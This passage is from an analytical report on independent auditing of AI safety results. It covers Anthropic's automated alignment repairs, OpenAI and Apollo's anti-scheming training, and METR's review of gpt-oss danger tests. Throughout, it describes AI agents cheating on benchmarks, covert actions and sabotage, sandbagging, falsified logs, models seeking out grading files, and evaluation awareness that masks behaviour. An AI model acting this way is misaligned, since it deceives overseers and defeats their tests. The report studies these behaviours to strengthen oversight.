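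Chen and colleagues also report that an agent can find a repair that works on the test it is optimising and almost nowhere else. When they scored the agents on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there but only 2% on a second benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third. A larger experiment with jailbreaks had a similar outcome. These results are a good reason to want a test that the developer did not choose.

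Claude models read the transcripts of 1,601 attempts by the agents and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported repair. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that Claude models noticed in other Claude models, so the true share may be higher.

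### The trial on Claude itself

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its safety training. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The 65% figure has the weakest support of any in the study, because the agent was optimising its Petri score and the team reports no held-out test for this trial.

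Anthropic adds that the solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. If that means 15,000 times fewer examples, the production procedure would use 30 million or more. The paper doesn't include this efficiency claim and compares the 2,400 examples only with training methods that other developers have published. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the comparison with its production procedure.

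### Whether anyone outside checked the result

Neither the paper nor Anthropic's post describes an outside check of the models, the data or the scoring. There may have been one that went unreported, but readers can't rely on that. Outsiders contributed in narrower ways. One of the three authors, Wen, is at the University of California, Berkeley, but an author cannot audit his own study. Surge AI, a data company, recruited the human researchers and had a second expert review each idea, which improves the human side of the comparison but does not test the repairs.

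Chen and colleagues also thank ten people for comments. One of them is Aleksandr Bowkis, whose paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns against trusting this kind of research too easily. A later version of the study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and claims only that the repairs "largely" preserve general ability. The comments may have prompted these changes, but the team does not explain them.

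No independent group has confirmed the result through a similar study either. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) reported in *A3* that another automated agent had reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak, but their work came from the same Anthropic fellowship programme. Clubic's French news report *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* quotes outside researchers who doubt that AI can do open-ended research alone, but they were not checking this study. Anthropic does seek outside review of some matters. Three days after publishing the study, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it planned an independent review by METR of incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

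### A plan for an audit

An auditor would need different evidence for each of the study's five main claims. The thresholds in this table are suggestions, and the auditor and Anthropic should agree on the final ones before any testing.

| Claim | Test | Finding that would overturn it | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repairs reduce all ten faults | Retrain each repair five times and score it on new scenarios | On any one fault, the repaired models do no better than the untrained one | Mostly public |
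| General ability largely survives | Compare the models on at least 800 instructions and on harmless requests that sound risky | A confirmed loss of over 5 points, or a clear rise in refusals | Mostly public |
| The agents beat experienced researchers | Let the researchers see their scores and revise, then score both sides on fresh questions | The revised human ideas do as well on most of the seven faults | The human submissions |
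| No cheating reached the reported repairs | Have people read the code and transcripts behind the ten winners | A winner that trained on imitated test questions | Internal |
| Sonnet 5 nearly matched production training | Test its model and the released Opus 4.8 on scenarios it never optimised | A gap much larger than 7 points | Internal |

The auditor should ask for records of every run, including abandoned ones, along with the computing logs, trained models, scores, all transcripts, and a list of the benchmarks and target models that the team considered and dropped. These records could help explain why the counts on the paper's charts add up to 1,660 methods when the team reports monitoring 1,601. Resubmissions might account for the difference, or 59 attempts might have gone unmonitored. The auditor should also measure the starting point again, because the team picked a model with plenty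 of room to improve for each fault, and the first score may have been low partly by chance.

All ten repairs are worth rerunning because it would cost only about $200. Five new half-hour training runs for each repair would take 25 hours on one chip, and scoring them might take as long again, at an assumed price of $4 an hour. Testing the instruction-following losses properly would need more prompts. Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, about 800 prompts would halve the smallest drop the team's check could detect, to around 6 points. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would lower that threshold further. To be fair to the 28 human researchers, each should get another eight hours, which would cost $33,600 in total at $150 an hour.

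In the ten main runs, the agents worked on one fault at a time, so a repair for sycophancy could have made a model more deceptive without affecting its score. The auditor should therefore test each repaired model for the other nine faults. The auditor should also add faults that the team left out, such as political bias, and tasks in which a model works alone for hours. For deception, the auditor should add a separate test of lying on instruction, which Chen and colleagues regard as a different mechanism from lying under pressure. The team did not examine whether the repairs last, so the auditor should also train some repaired models further on ordinary tasks and test them again.

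Bowkis and colleagues worry that automated safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The summary on the website of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives several reasons, including that agents under pressure to score well end up with the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch, and that models with shared training tend to make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues reply that their task is safer because benchmarks fixed in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, decide whether a repair works. This answers part of the worry, but the team chose the benchmarks, and AI judges score some of them. An external auditor could add scoring the developer did not choose by using another company's model both to conduct Petri's test conversations and to grade them. The auditor could also check that model's grading with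 planted failures, and have people grade a few hundred conversations without knowing which model produced them.

Outsiders could do much of this without Anthropic's permission. The models under repair are open, Petri is public, and the team has released its code and benchmarks. If the release includes the programs behind the ten winning repairs, anyone with a suitable chip can rerun them. If it doesn't, outsiders can still run new agents or rebuild the best deception repair, which the paper describes in detail. They cannot reproduce the exact scores, because the team used a private set of test questions. Only Anthropic can supply the complete list of runs, the agents' transcripts, the early version of Opus 4.8, and the size of its production training.

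### Whether the result needs an audit

Auditing every research paper would be a poor use of scarce auditors. Even the lightest audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale takes weeks and costs an estimated $300,000 or more, though it covers a whole company. Agents can also produce research much faster than auditors could check it, so requiring an audit before each paper is published would delay useful safety work. Peer review costs far less. Reviewers rarely rerun experiments, but they can spot an unfair comparison or an overconfident title, and researchers who want to build on the method can check the rest later. Most of the evidence against the study's stronger claims comes from its own appendices, and a company that expected every paper to be audited might be less candid and leave such material out.

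These arguments are convincing for the work on small open models, and public replication should be enough there, as it was for DeepMind's report on SAEs. Replication may never happen, since few researchers make a career of repeating other people's results, but a funder could solve that for a small fraction of the price of an audit.

The trial on Claude is different because outsiders can't replicate it at all. Anthropic calls its results early positive signals, and an audit can wait while they remain only that. An audit would become worthwhile if Anthropic trained a released model this way, cited the 65% in a risk report as evidence that its safety training works, or reduced human review of that training because the agents had outscored the researchers. A regulator would also need an audit if it let a developer rely on automated repairs. Each audit could cover only the claim in use. For a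 released model, auditors would test it before release on scenarios the agent never optimised for and check what the new training had made worse.

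## OpenAI and Apollo's test of training against covert behaviour

In September 2025, nearly a year before Anthropic published its automated repairs, OpenAI and Apollo Research released a joint study on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo is an outside organisation that specialises in testing for scheming. The study tested a training method that cut covert behaviour in two OpenAI models by about 97%, though some serious cases remained.

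A partial result of this kind is unusually hard to check. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) explains that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it better.

Current models seldom follow long secret plans, so the researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the study, Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025) calls these actions a proxy for the more coherent scheming that Apollo expects from future models.

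### How the training worked

The test used deliberative alignment, an OpenAI technique that teaches a model to reason from written rules before it acts. The main rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, to assume that a doubtful action breaks the rules, and to refuse and alert someone if it cannot comply. The rules also reject excuses, such as the claim that a lie serves the greater good.

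The researchers started with the released versions of o3 and o4-mini, which had already gone through OpenAI's ordinary safety training. They gave the models training tasks with the rules in the prompt and kept only the responses in which a model behaved well and cited the rules in its reasoning. They then trained the models to produce such responses without the rules in the prompt, so that the models would have to recall the rules.

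The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training strengthens the higher-scoring behaviour. The score depended only on what the model did. Scoring the chain of thought as well might have taught the models to write reasoning that scored well. Hobbhahn acknowledges that the earlier step put some pressure of this kind on the reasoning, because the researchers had selected responses partly for what the reasoning said.

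The training tasks covered only one kind of covert action. In each, the model had a job it could not finish without secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to decline and say why. Since a model could score perfectly on these by declining every task, the researchers added nearly identical tasks that it could finish honestly.

### What the tests found

The tests were much more varied, with 26 evaluations that included more than 180 environments, or simulated situations. OpenAI says that different researchers built them independently of the training tasks. They checked for behaviours such as sabotage, reward hacking and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In one, the model has to record readings that exceed a permitted limit, but it can avoid a penalty by falsifying the log.

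OpenAI and Apollo Research report the same covert-action rates. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) also gives the share of responses in which the models said they were being tested.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Stated awareness of a test, o3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
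| Stated awareness of a test, o4-mini | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The fall in covert actions is impressive given how much the tests differed from the training tasks. The researchers also counted these actions carefully. According to Hobbhahn, about six people spent several days reading the chain of thought behind every suspected case, and they counted a case only if the model had clearly stated that it intended to deceive.

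This strict rule avoids false accusations against the models, but the count would also have fallen if the training had merely taught them to stop writing down their intentions, without changing their actions. Hobbhahn says a looser count would roughly double all the figures, which suggests that the actions themselves became rarer. But he gave that estimate offhand in a talk, and an auditor would want the exact count based on actions alone.

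OpenAI also tested the effect of the training on an internal set of conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that it measured this differently, so the figures are not directly comparable with the others, and says that it does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller. This result is probably more relevant to how the models would treat ordinary users.

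### The failures that remained

Some of the remaining covert actions were serious. In some cases the model never mentioned the rules. In others it cited the rule against deception and then deceived anyway. Very rarely, it invented a rule or reversed a real one, reasoning that the main rule required it to lie. Hobbhahn compares this to motivated reasoning in people, but says his team did not study it in detail.

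The researchers also tested whether the method worked on a model that already had a bad goal. They first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage a successor called "GPT-5", which was only a name in the simulation, and then gave o4-mini the anti-scheming training. The model became much less likely to attempt sabotage, and when it did, it often disclosed this, sometimes even by emailing people. But when the researchers searched for weaknesses, they still found situations in which it carried out the sabotage in secret.

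Further training weakened the effect slightly. The researchers gave the trained o4-mini extra coding practice, using over 100 times the computing power of the anti-scheming training. Its covert-action rate then rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the share of responses that cited the rules fell from 81.5% to 65.8%. The covert-action rate was still far below the original 8.7%, so the effect was fairly durable. But a developer who tested a model before its final round of training would underestimate the rate.

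The test was a fairly easy case for the anti-scheming training, because nobody had trained or told the models to resist it. A model with a secret goal might appear to accept the training in order to keep that goal.

### How much evaluation awareness might explain

A model can pass 26 tests of honesty by becoming more honest, or by getting better at recognising such tests and behaving well in them. After the training, o3 said it was being tested roughly twice as often as before, and o4-mini six times as often. The researchers counted only clear statements, such as that a task was a test of the model's alignment. They left out vaguer remarks, such as that the situation might be a simulation, so the true figures are probably higher.

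OpenAI and Apollo edited o3's reasoning to find out whether awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. When they replaced reasoning that mentioned a test with reasoning that did not, and let the model continue, the covert-action rate rose from 13% to 24%. When they added awareness of a test to reasoning that had none, the rate fell from 24% to 18%. (The transcript of Hobbhahn's talk labels the rise from 13% to 24% as evaluation awareness, evidently a slip for covert actions.) Recognising a test therefore makes o3 take fewer covert actions, but does not eliminate them.

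Stated awareness of being tested could account for some of the improvement. In a rough worst case, if every response in which a trained model mentioned a test would otherwise have been covert, o3's covert rate after training would have been 4.9% instead of 0.4%, still far below the 13% before training. The rate for o4-mini would have been 5.8%, only a third below its rate before training.

Models may also recognise a test without saying so. Suppose the trained o3 silently recognised every test, and this cut its covert actions by 46%, the larger of the two effects in the editing experiment. Its rate would have fallen from 13% to about 7%, so something else would have to explain the rest of the drop to 0.4%. But the 46% apparently describes o3 before the anti-scheming training, so it may not apply to the trained model. If the training taught the model to be honest specifically when it recognised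 a test, awareness could explain nearly all of the improvement.

Hobbhahn thinks awareness very likely explains some of the fall but not all of it. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, although nobody can say how much of the fall is due to awareness.

### How models reason about grading

Researchers from both organisations then studied where the awareness came from. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined a stage of o3's training, before any safety training, in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities. During this stage, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although nobody had trained it on such tests.

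Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured what they call metagaming, meaning any reasoning about scoring or oversight that comes from outside the scenario. For example, a model might consider whether a hidden check will catch a shortcut it is about to take. Metagaming increased in tests of ordinary capabilities too. In the log-falsification test, it rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so the increase wasn't simply due to longer reasoning.

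The changes between the end of this stretch and the release of o3 are harder to interpret. In the log-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped putting its thoughts about grading into words. In an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would supposedly prevent the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

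A model's chain of thought cannot reveal its motives if the model no longer writes its reasons down. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore tried to infer a model's motives from its behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model is trying to do what its developer wants, and the second should be more honest if it is trying to get a high score.

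They avoided stating these preferences in the prompt because a model might suspect a trick and give the answer it thought the testers wanted. To check the method, they trained three other models, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. A copy of o3 from late in its capability training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, reports a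 similar pattern in the log-falsification test.

These copies had received no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show that the released o3 behaves this way, or that o3 does after anti-scheming training. It does make the less flattering explanation of the 2025 result more plausible, because a model that cares mainly about its score will look honest whenever it thinks honesty earns points. Højmark and colleagues also cite the 2025 study's finding that the training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. An auditor could run the two-copy experiment on the models that had anti-scheming training. If o3 still kept its promises when it believed the grader rewarded breaking them, the 0.4% figure would be much more convincing.

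### What Apollo added and what an audit would need

Apollo had far more access than most outside evaluators get. OpenAI led most of the training, and Apollo led the evaluations and analysis. For about six months, Apollo could read the models' hidden chain of thought, at a limited rate. Without that access, it could not have measured evaluation awareness or confirmed that the covert actions were deliberate. Apollo also published, under its own name, its conclusion that the method as studied is "not sufficient for future models".

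However, Apollo had also built training environments for the method, so it was partly testing its own work. Its account shows little sign of bias, since a good deal of it covers reasons to doubt the result. But a partner that has spent months on a method has some reason to hope it works, and may overlook the same problems as the developer. An audit is done by people who did not help develop the method.

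The choice of method also limited what the study could establish. Deliberative alignment was OpenAI's own technique, and Hobbhahn describes it as the company's best at the time. The study therefore tested how well OpenAI's preferred method worked under fairly favourable conditions. An auditor would instead start from a claim OpenAI was relying on, perhaps in deciding whether to release a model.

The two teams shared the data for the anti-scheming training and the tests, but Apollo knew much less about how OpenAI had originally trained o3. Hobbhahn reports that the late copy from the capability training sometimes began a task by searching for the grading program before looking at the instructions. He could only guess why, and suggested that OpenAI might have accidentally left grading files in some training environments. He also called this copy a different model that OpenAI did not intend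 to deploy, whereas Schoen and Nitishinskaya later identified the run as part of o3's training. Both descriptions may be accurate, but an auditor would have to establish how the copy relates to the released model.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes giving outsiders more access to training, through tests of copies of the model saved during training, inspections of the training data, and reviews of how the developer responded to warning signs. The 2025 study included some tests of saved copies, but Apollo inspected only the data for the added training. Apollo hopes to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in the proposal. Still, the log-falsification results support it, because somebody who tested only the released o3 would have seen misaligned actions in 0.7% of cases without knowing that the rate had once been 95.2%.

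Control over publication is another difference from an audit. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with organisations that test models before release. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before publishing research based on the work. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. The terms of the joint study may have been different, and Apollo's critical verdict shows that OpenAI tolerated some criticism. But requiring written approval lets the developer block publication, and readers cannot tell what it has blocked.

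OpenAI and Apollo also produced the follow-up studies, so these are not independent confirmation. Outsiders could try the same training on an open model but, as with Anthropic's trial on Claude, they cannot repeat the result itself, because OpenAI has not released the weights of o3 and o4-mini and hides their full reasoning. In this case, though, one outside organisation, Apollo, has seen much of the evidence.

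### Later models

Apollo has continued to test new models and summarises its findings in *Scheming research*. GPT-5 behaved deceptively in some scenarios and regularly reasoned about the purpose of the tests. Apollo found low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage in GPT-5.4, comparable to those of two earlier models. In July 2026, Apollo reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

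These findings concern whole models, so they don't show how well the anti-scheming training works. Several are also relative, so if each new model is slightly worse than the last, every report could find no substantial increase while the risk grew considerably. The findings also depend on which behaviour is measured. Højmark and colleagues note that METR recorded more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

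Evaluation awareness has become a bigger obstacle in some models from other companies. Hobbhahn says Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness in 54% of cases on Apollo's strictest measure and 80% on a slightly looser one, and that he could no longer trust the model's results. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed.

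## The outside review of OpenAI's danger tests for gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller sister model as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and train further. Before the release, OpenAI trained the larger model for harmful use to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI reported that even this version stayed below its "High" danger level in biology and cybersecurity. METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method, as did SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang.

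The danger levels come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling severe risks. In biology, a model counts as High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond the help they could get without it.

If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can add a filter, ban some users or withdraw the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company cannot add protections to released weights or revoke access to them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise describes the spread of open weights as irreversible. OpenAI therefore could not have undone a mistaken release, though it could have ended an unnecessary delay by releasing the weights.

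### How OpenAI tested the model

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They played this role using OpenAI's best training techniques, which few real attackers could match. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking contests and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

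The biology results depend on the test and on the experts chosen for comparison.

| Test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile) or 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Above the first, not above the second |
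| ProtocolQA, errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median) or 54% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned model with o3, because it had already judged o3 to be below High. Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge and did worse on their other biology tests. In OpenAI's model card, o3 is ahead on the multiple-choice test too, probably because the card used the release version of gpt-oss-120b and the paper used a slightly earlier one. In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3 on the professional puzzles. No model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints.

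SecureBio, an outside organization, also ran biology tests on a fine-tuned version of the model. OpenAI supplied that version, and SecureBio did not attempt its own. According to the model card, the fine-tuned version generally did better than DeepSeek's open model R1 but was less reliable than o3.

OpenAI also argued for the release on the grounds that other open models were already about as capable in biology. It first compared gpt-oss-120b mainly with R1, then added two stronger models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, when they came out partway through the work. The comparison somewhat overstated gpt-oss-120b's relative capability, because the team did not fine-tune the other models. But Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this argument alone, since a series of releases with small increases in capability could eventually bring open models to High capability.

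### Why a weak attempt would prove nothing

If testers did a poor job of eliciting a model's abilities, a low danger score is almost no evidence about what a determined attacker could do, and after an open release attackers can keep trying for years. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from the UK's AI Security Institute, which let models process 100 million tokens (words or word-fragments) instead of 10 million in a simulated cyberattack. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the larger budget. OpenAI says testers should call such a score a lower bound on the model's ability.

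Incentives make this worse. A developer that wants a high score on a mathematics benchmark has every reason to keep improving its attempt, but one that wants to release a model has a reason to stop once the danger score looks acceptable. Outsiders should therefore look closely at how hard OpenAI tried, although the incentive doesn't mean that the company stopped early.

There is decent evidence that OpenAI tried hard to raise the model's scores. Having the model answer biology questions many times and taking the most common answer did not help, and three further methods in cybersecurity added no more than four points each. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and more extensive retraining might have helped. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones, and a well-funded attacker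 working offline could perhaps make that many. The "below High" rating therefore applies to an attacker with roughly the assumed resources.

### What METR saw and what it could ask for

METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The transcripts and the draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, which the team had already fine-tuned in a similar way. METR and the other reviewers then questioned the researchers in a one-hour meeting. After receiving recommendations from METR and the other reviewers, OpenAI ran its fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI later told METR which of its recommendations it had adopted, and METR compared this account with the published paper.

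The timing let METR improve the experiment before OpenAI relied on it. A reviewer who sees only a finished paper can object to a missing test but rarely gets one added. The disadvantage is that METR examined the method on o4-mini instead of gpt-oss-120b. This was a sensible stand-in, because the two models performed about equally well on general benchmarks, and versions of them that did not refuse requests also performed about equally well on biological ones. But the materials METR lists include no transcripts from gpt-oss-120b, and METR does not report rerunning any test. METR reviewed the methodology, so a bug in the final run could have gone unnoticed.

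OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. A proposal had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. That deadline is understandable before a launch, but it would rule out, for example, a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model. Such a trial might take months, but it would measure the model's help to novices much more directly than a quiz does.

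OpenAI did not ask METR to judge several other matters:

- whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or how capable the model was overall
- whether OpenAI had good reasons for its danger thresholds, as opposed to whether it had stated those reasons clearly
- what an attacker with more resources could do, or what might happen if, say, a biology start-up retrained the model extensively and released the result for others to use

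The last exclusion matters because the released weights are available to governments and large companies as well as to the attacker OpenAI imagined.

OpenAI later said it chose a review over independent tests because the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. That is a good reason not to ask METR to repeat the training, but a weaker one for not having METR check the results, since reading transcripts or rerunning a sample of tests on the fine-tuned model would have taken far less computing.

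### What OpenAI changed

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. METR reports that OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17. METR judges that OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent ones and partly addressed the other.

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check the ProtocolQA results further | Fixed problems in the test and reran all the models | Implemented |
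| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added lab procedures into which o3 had inserted errors | Implemented |
| Show how scores change with more computing at test time | Published charts | Implemented |
| State the attacker's assumed budget, skills and data | Described the attacker in the paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from genuine inability | Reported refusals separately | Implemented |
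| Give clear criteria for High, and justify including ProtocolQA | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but published no criteria | Partly addressed |

OpenAI implemented five of METR's seven recommendations on elicitation, two of the six on additional tests, and one of the three requests for other information. It did not adopt the one safeguard METR suggested. METR's figures add up to eight recommendations fully implemented, so OpenAI's count of nine may include the one that METR considers partly addressed.

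OpenAI's totals cover all the reviewers and are harder to reconcile with METR's. In the model card, OpenAI counts 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent, and says it acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other reviewers made only five, yet six of the urgent recommendations would have to be theirs. Perhaps two reviewers made the same recommendation and only one called it urgent. An auditor would publish a numbered list of the recommendations with the outcome of each.

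The model card gives reasons for declining three urgent recommendations. None is among METR's six, so another reviewer presumably marked them as urgent.

One recommendation was to let the model attempt every test several times and keep the best result. OpenAI replied that it had done part of this elsewhere and expected little benefit from doing the rest. The small gains in cybersecurity support that expectation, although a few points could matter for a model close to a threshold.

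Another reviewer proposed dropping ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI said that the test provided evidence no other test did, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. That response was reasonable, since an imperfect test is usually better than none, but it also suited the company because ProtocolQA was one of the few biology tests on which the model clearly fell short of experts.

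The third proposal was to estimate how much an open model could help with requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI answered that closed models seldom refuse the harmless stand-in questions that make up most of its tests, so the comparison would show little about malicious tasks. If so, the limitation is in the tests, and better questions might have made the comparison worthwhile.

### The ProtocolQA correction

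ProtocolQA received so much attention because o3 had already outscored the experts on the other three biology tests in use at the time. If o3 had outscored them on ProtocolQA too, OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for rating o3, or any similar model, below High.

OpenAI's version has 108 questions. Each describes a common laboratory procedure containing a serious error, gives the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience provided the human scores. METR asked for further checks and reports that an earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI fixed the problems and reran the test on every model. METR doesn't say what had gone wrong, but one possibility is that models with a web browser could look up the original procedures. OpenAI mentions rerunning o3 with a list of blocked websites.

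The error had made the models look too dangerous, so correcting it lowered their scores and helped the case for release. That is a reason for caution, because people tend to look harder for errors in results they dislike. The correction is more credible because an outsider had asked for the checks and OpenAI applied it to all the models alike. METR gives no scores from before the correction, so readers of its account can't tell whether any model had previously beaten the experts.

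OpenAI also built TroubleshootingBench, a test based on procedures that scientists had used themselves and written up for it, and that do not appear online. This was probably the most valuable change, because a model cannot look up the answers, and the results were consistent with those of the corrected test. But the new test has only 52 questions, so a model's score of 30% could be off by about 12 points in either direction, a range that includes the experts' 36.4%. Only 12 experts took the test, so that 36.4% depends largely on the best two or three of them.

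### The thresholds OpenAI did not share

OpenAI defines High in words, so someone must decide which test scores would count as High. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it uses "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

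The published results could put the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b at High or below it, depending on which of two plausible rules fills the gap. If a model counts as High once it beats the 80th-percentile expert on any one biology test, gpt-oss-120b is High, because it beat that expert's 63% on hands-on knowledge. If a model has to beat the experts on every test, gpt-oss-120b is below High. The rule would also need to define "experts". METR's statement that o3 had beaten them on three of four tests appears to use the 63% figure, since o3 did not beat the 80% one.

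Pre-registration reassures outsiders only if someone outside the company can later confirm what the company wrote down and when. Thresholds in OpenAI's own files may well restrain its staff, but an outsider cannot rule out that the company changed them after seeing the scores, or set them so high that no model like o3 could reach them. An auditor could rerun every test, get the same scores as OpenAI, and still be unable to say whether the model was below High.

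OpenAI has a fair argument for using judgement. If it had applied a fixed cut-off to the faulty version of ProtocolQA, it might have classed a model as dangerous because of a bug. METR accepts that fixed thresholds are awkward when a developer adds new tests, and suggests that developers update them regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. METR had already signed a non-disclosure agreement, so OpenAI could easily have given it a dated copy of the thresholds before testing gpt-oss-120b and recorded any later departure from them. The model card does give one number, 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, as an "indicative threshold", but it does not explain how OpenAI combines the tests into a verdict.

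The thresholds still matter because OpenAI listed ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench among its biology tests as recently as June 2026. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating two of its newest closed models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Because OpenAI can put safeguards around closed models, the exact thresholds matter less for them than they will for future open models. Wallace and colleagues think even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

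### Confidentiality and the one edit

METR's non-disclosure agreement required it to send its account of the review to OpenAI for approval before publishing. METR says the approval process led to one material edit but did not change its conclusions. Its discussion of the criteria for High had originally mentioned differences between the early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because OpenAI considers the content of such drafts confidential.

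Companies have good reasons to keep drafts private, since researchers write more freely when they don't expect outsiders to quote their drafts. But the edit removed information about the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had not fully met. The differences may have been trivial, or they may have shown that OpenAI had considered publishing clearer criteria. METR did the next best thing by disclosing the edit and its subject, so readers at least know what kind of information is missing.

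A sample contract term that OpenAI published in November 2025 ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. If METR's agreement has a similar term and the draft contains no trade secrets, METR could describe the differences in the second half of 2027.

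## OpenAI's finding that a training error did no clear harm, and its outside reviews

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had broken one of its own safety rules while training several released models. In some reinforcement learning runs, the AI models that scored the outputs could also read the chain of thought. OpenAI investigated and found no clear reductions in how well an observer could monitor the models through their reasoning, though it did not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Three outside organisations commented on a draft of the analysis, but the models were already in use. For gpt-oss, outsiders had reviewed the method before the release.

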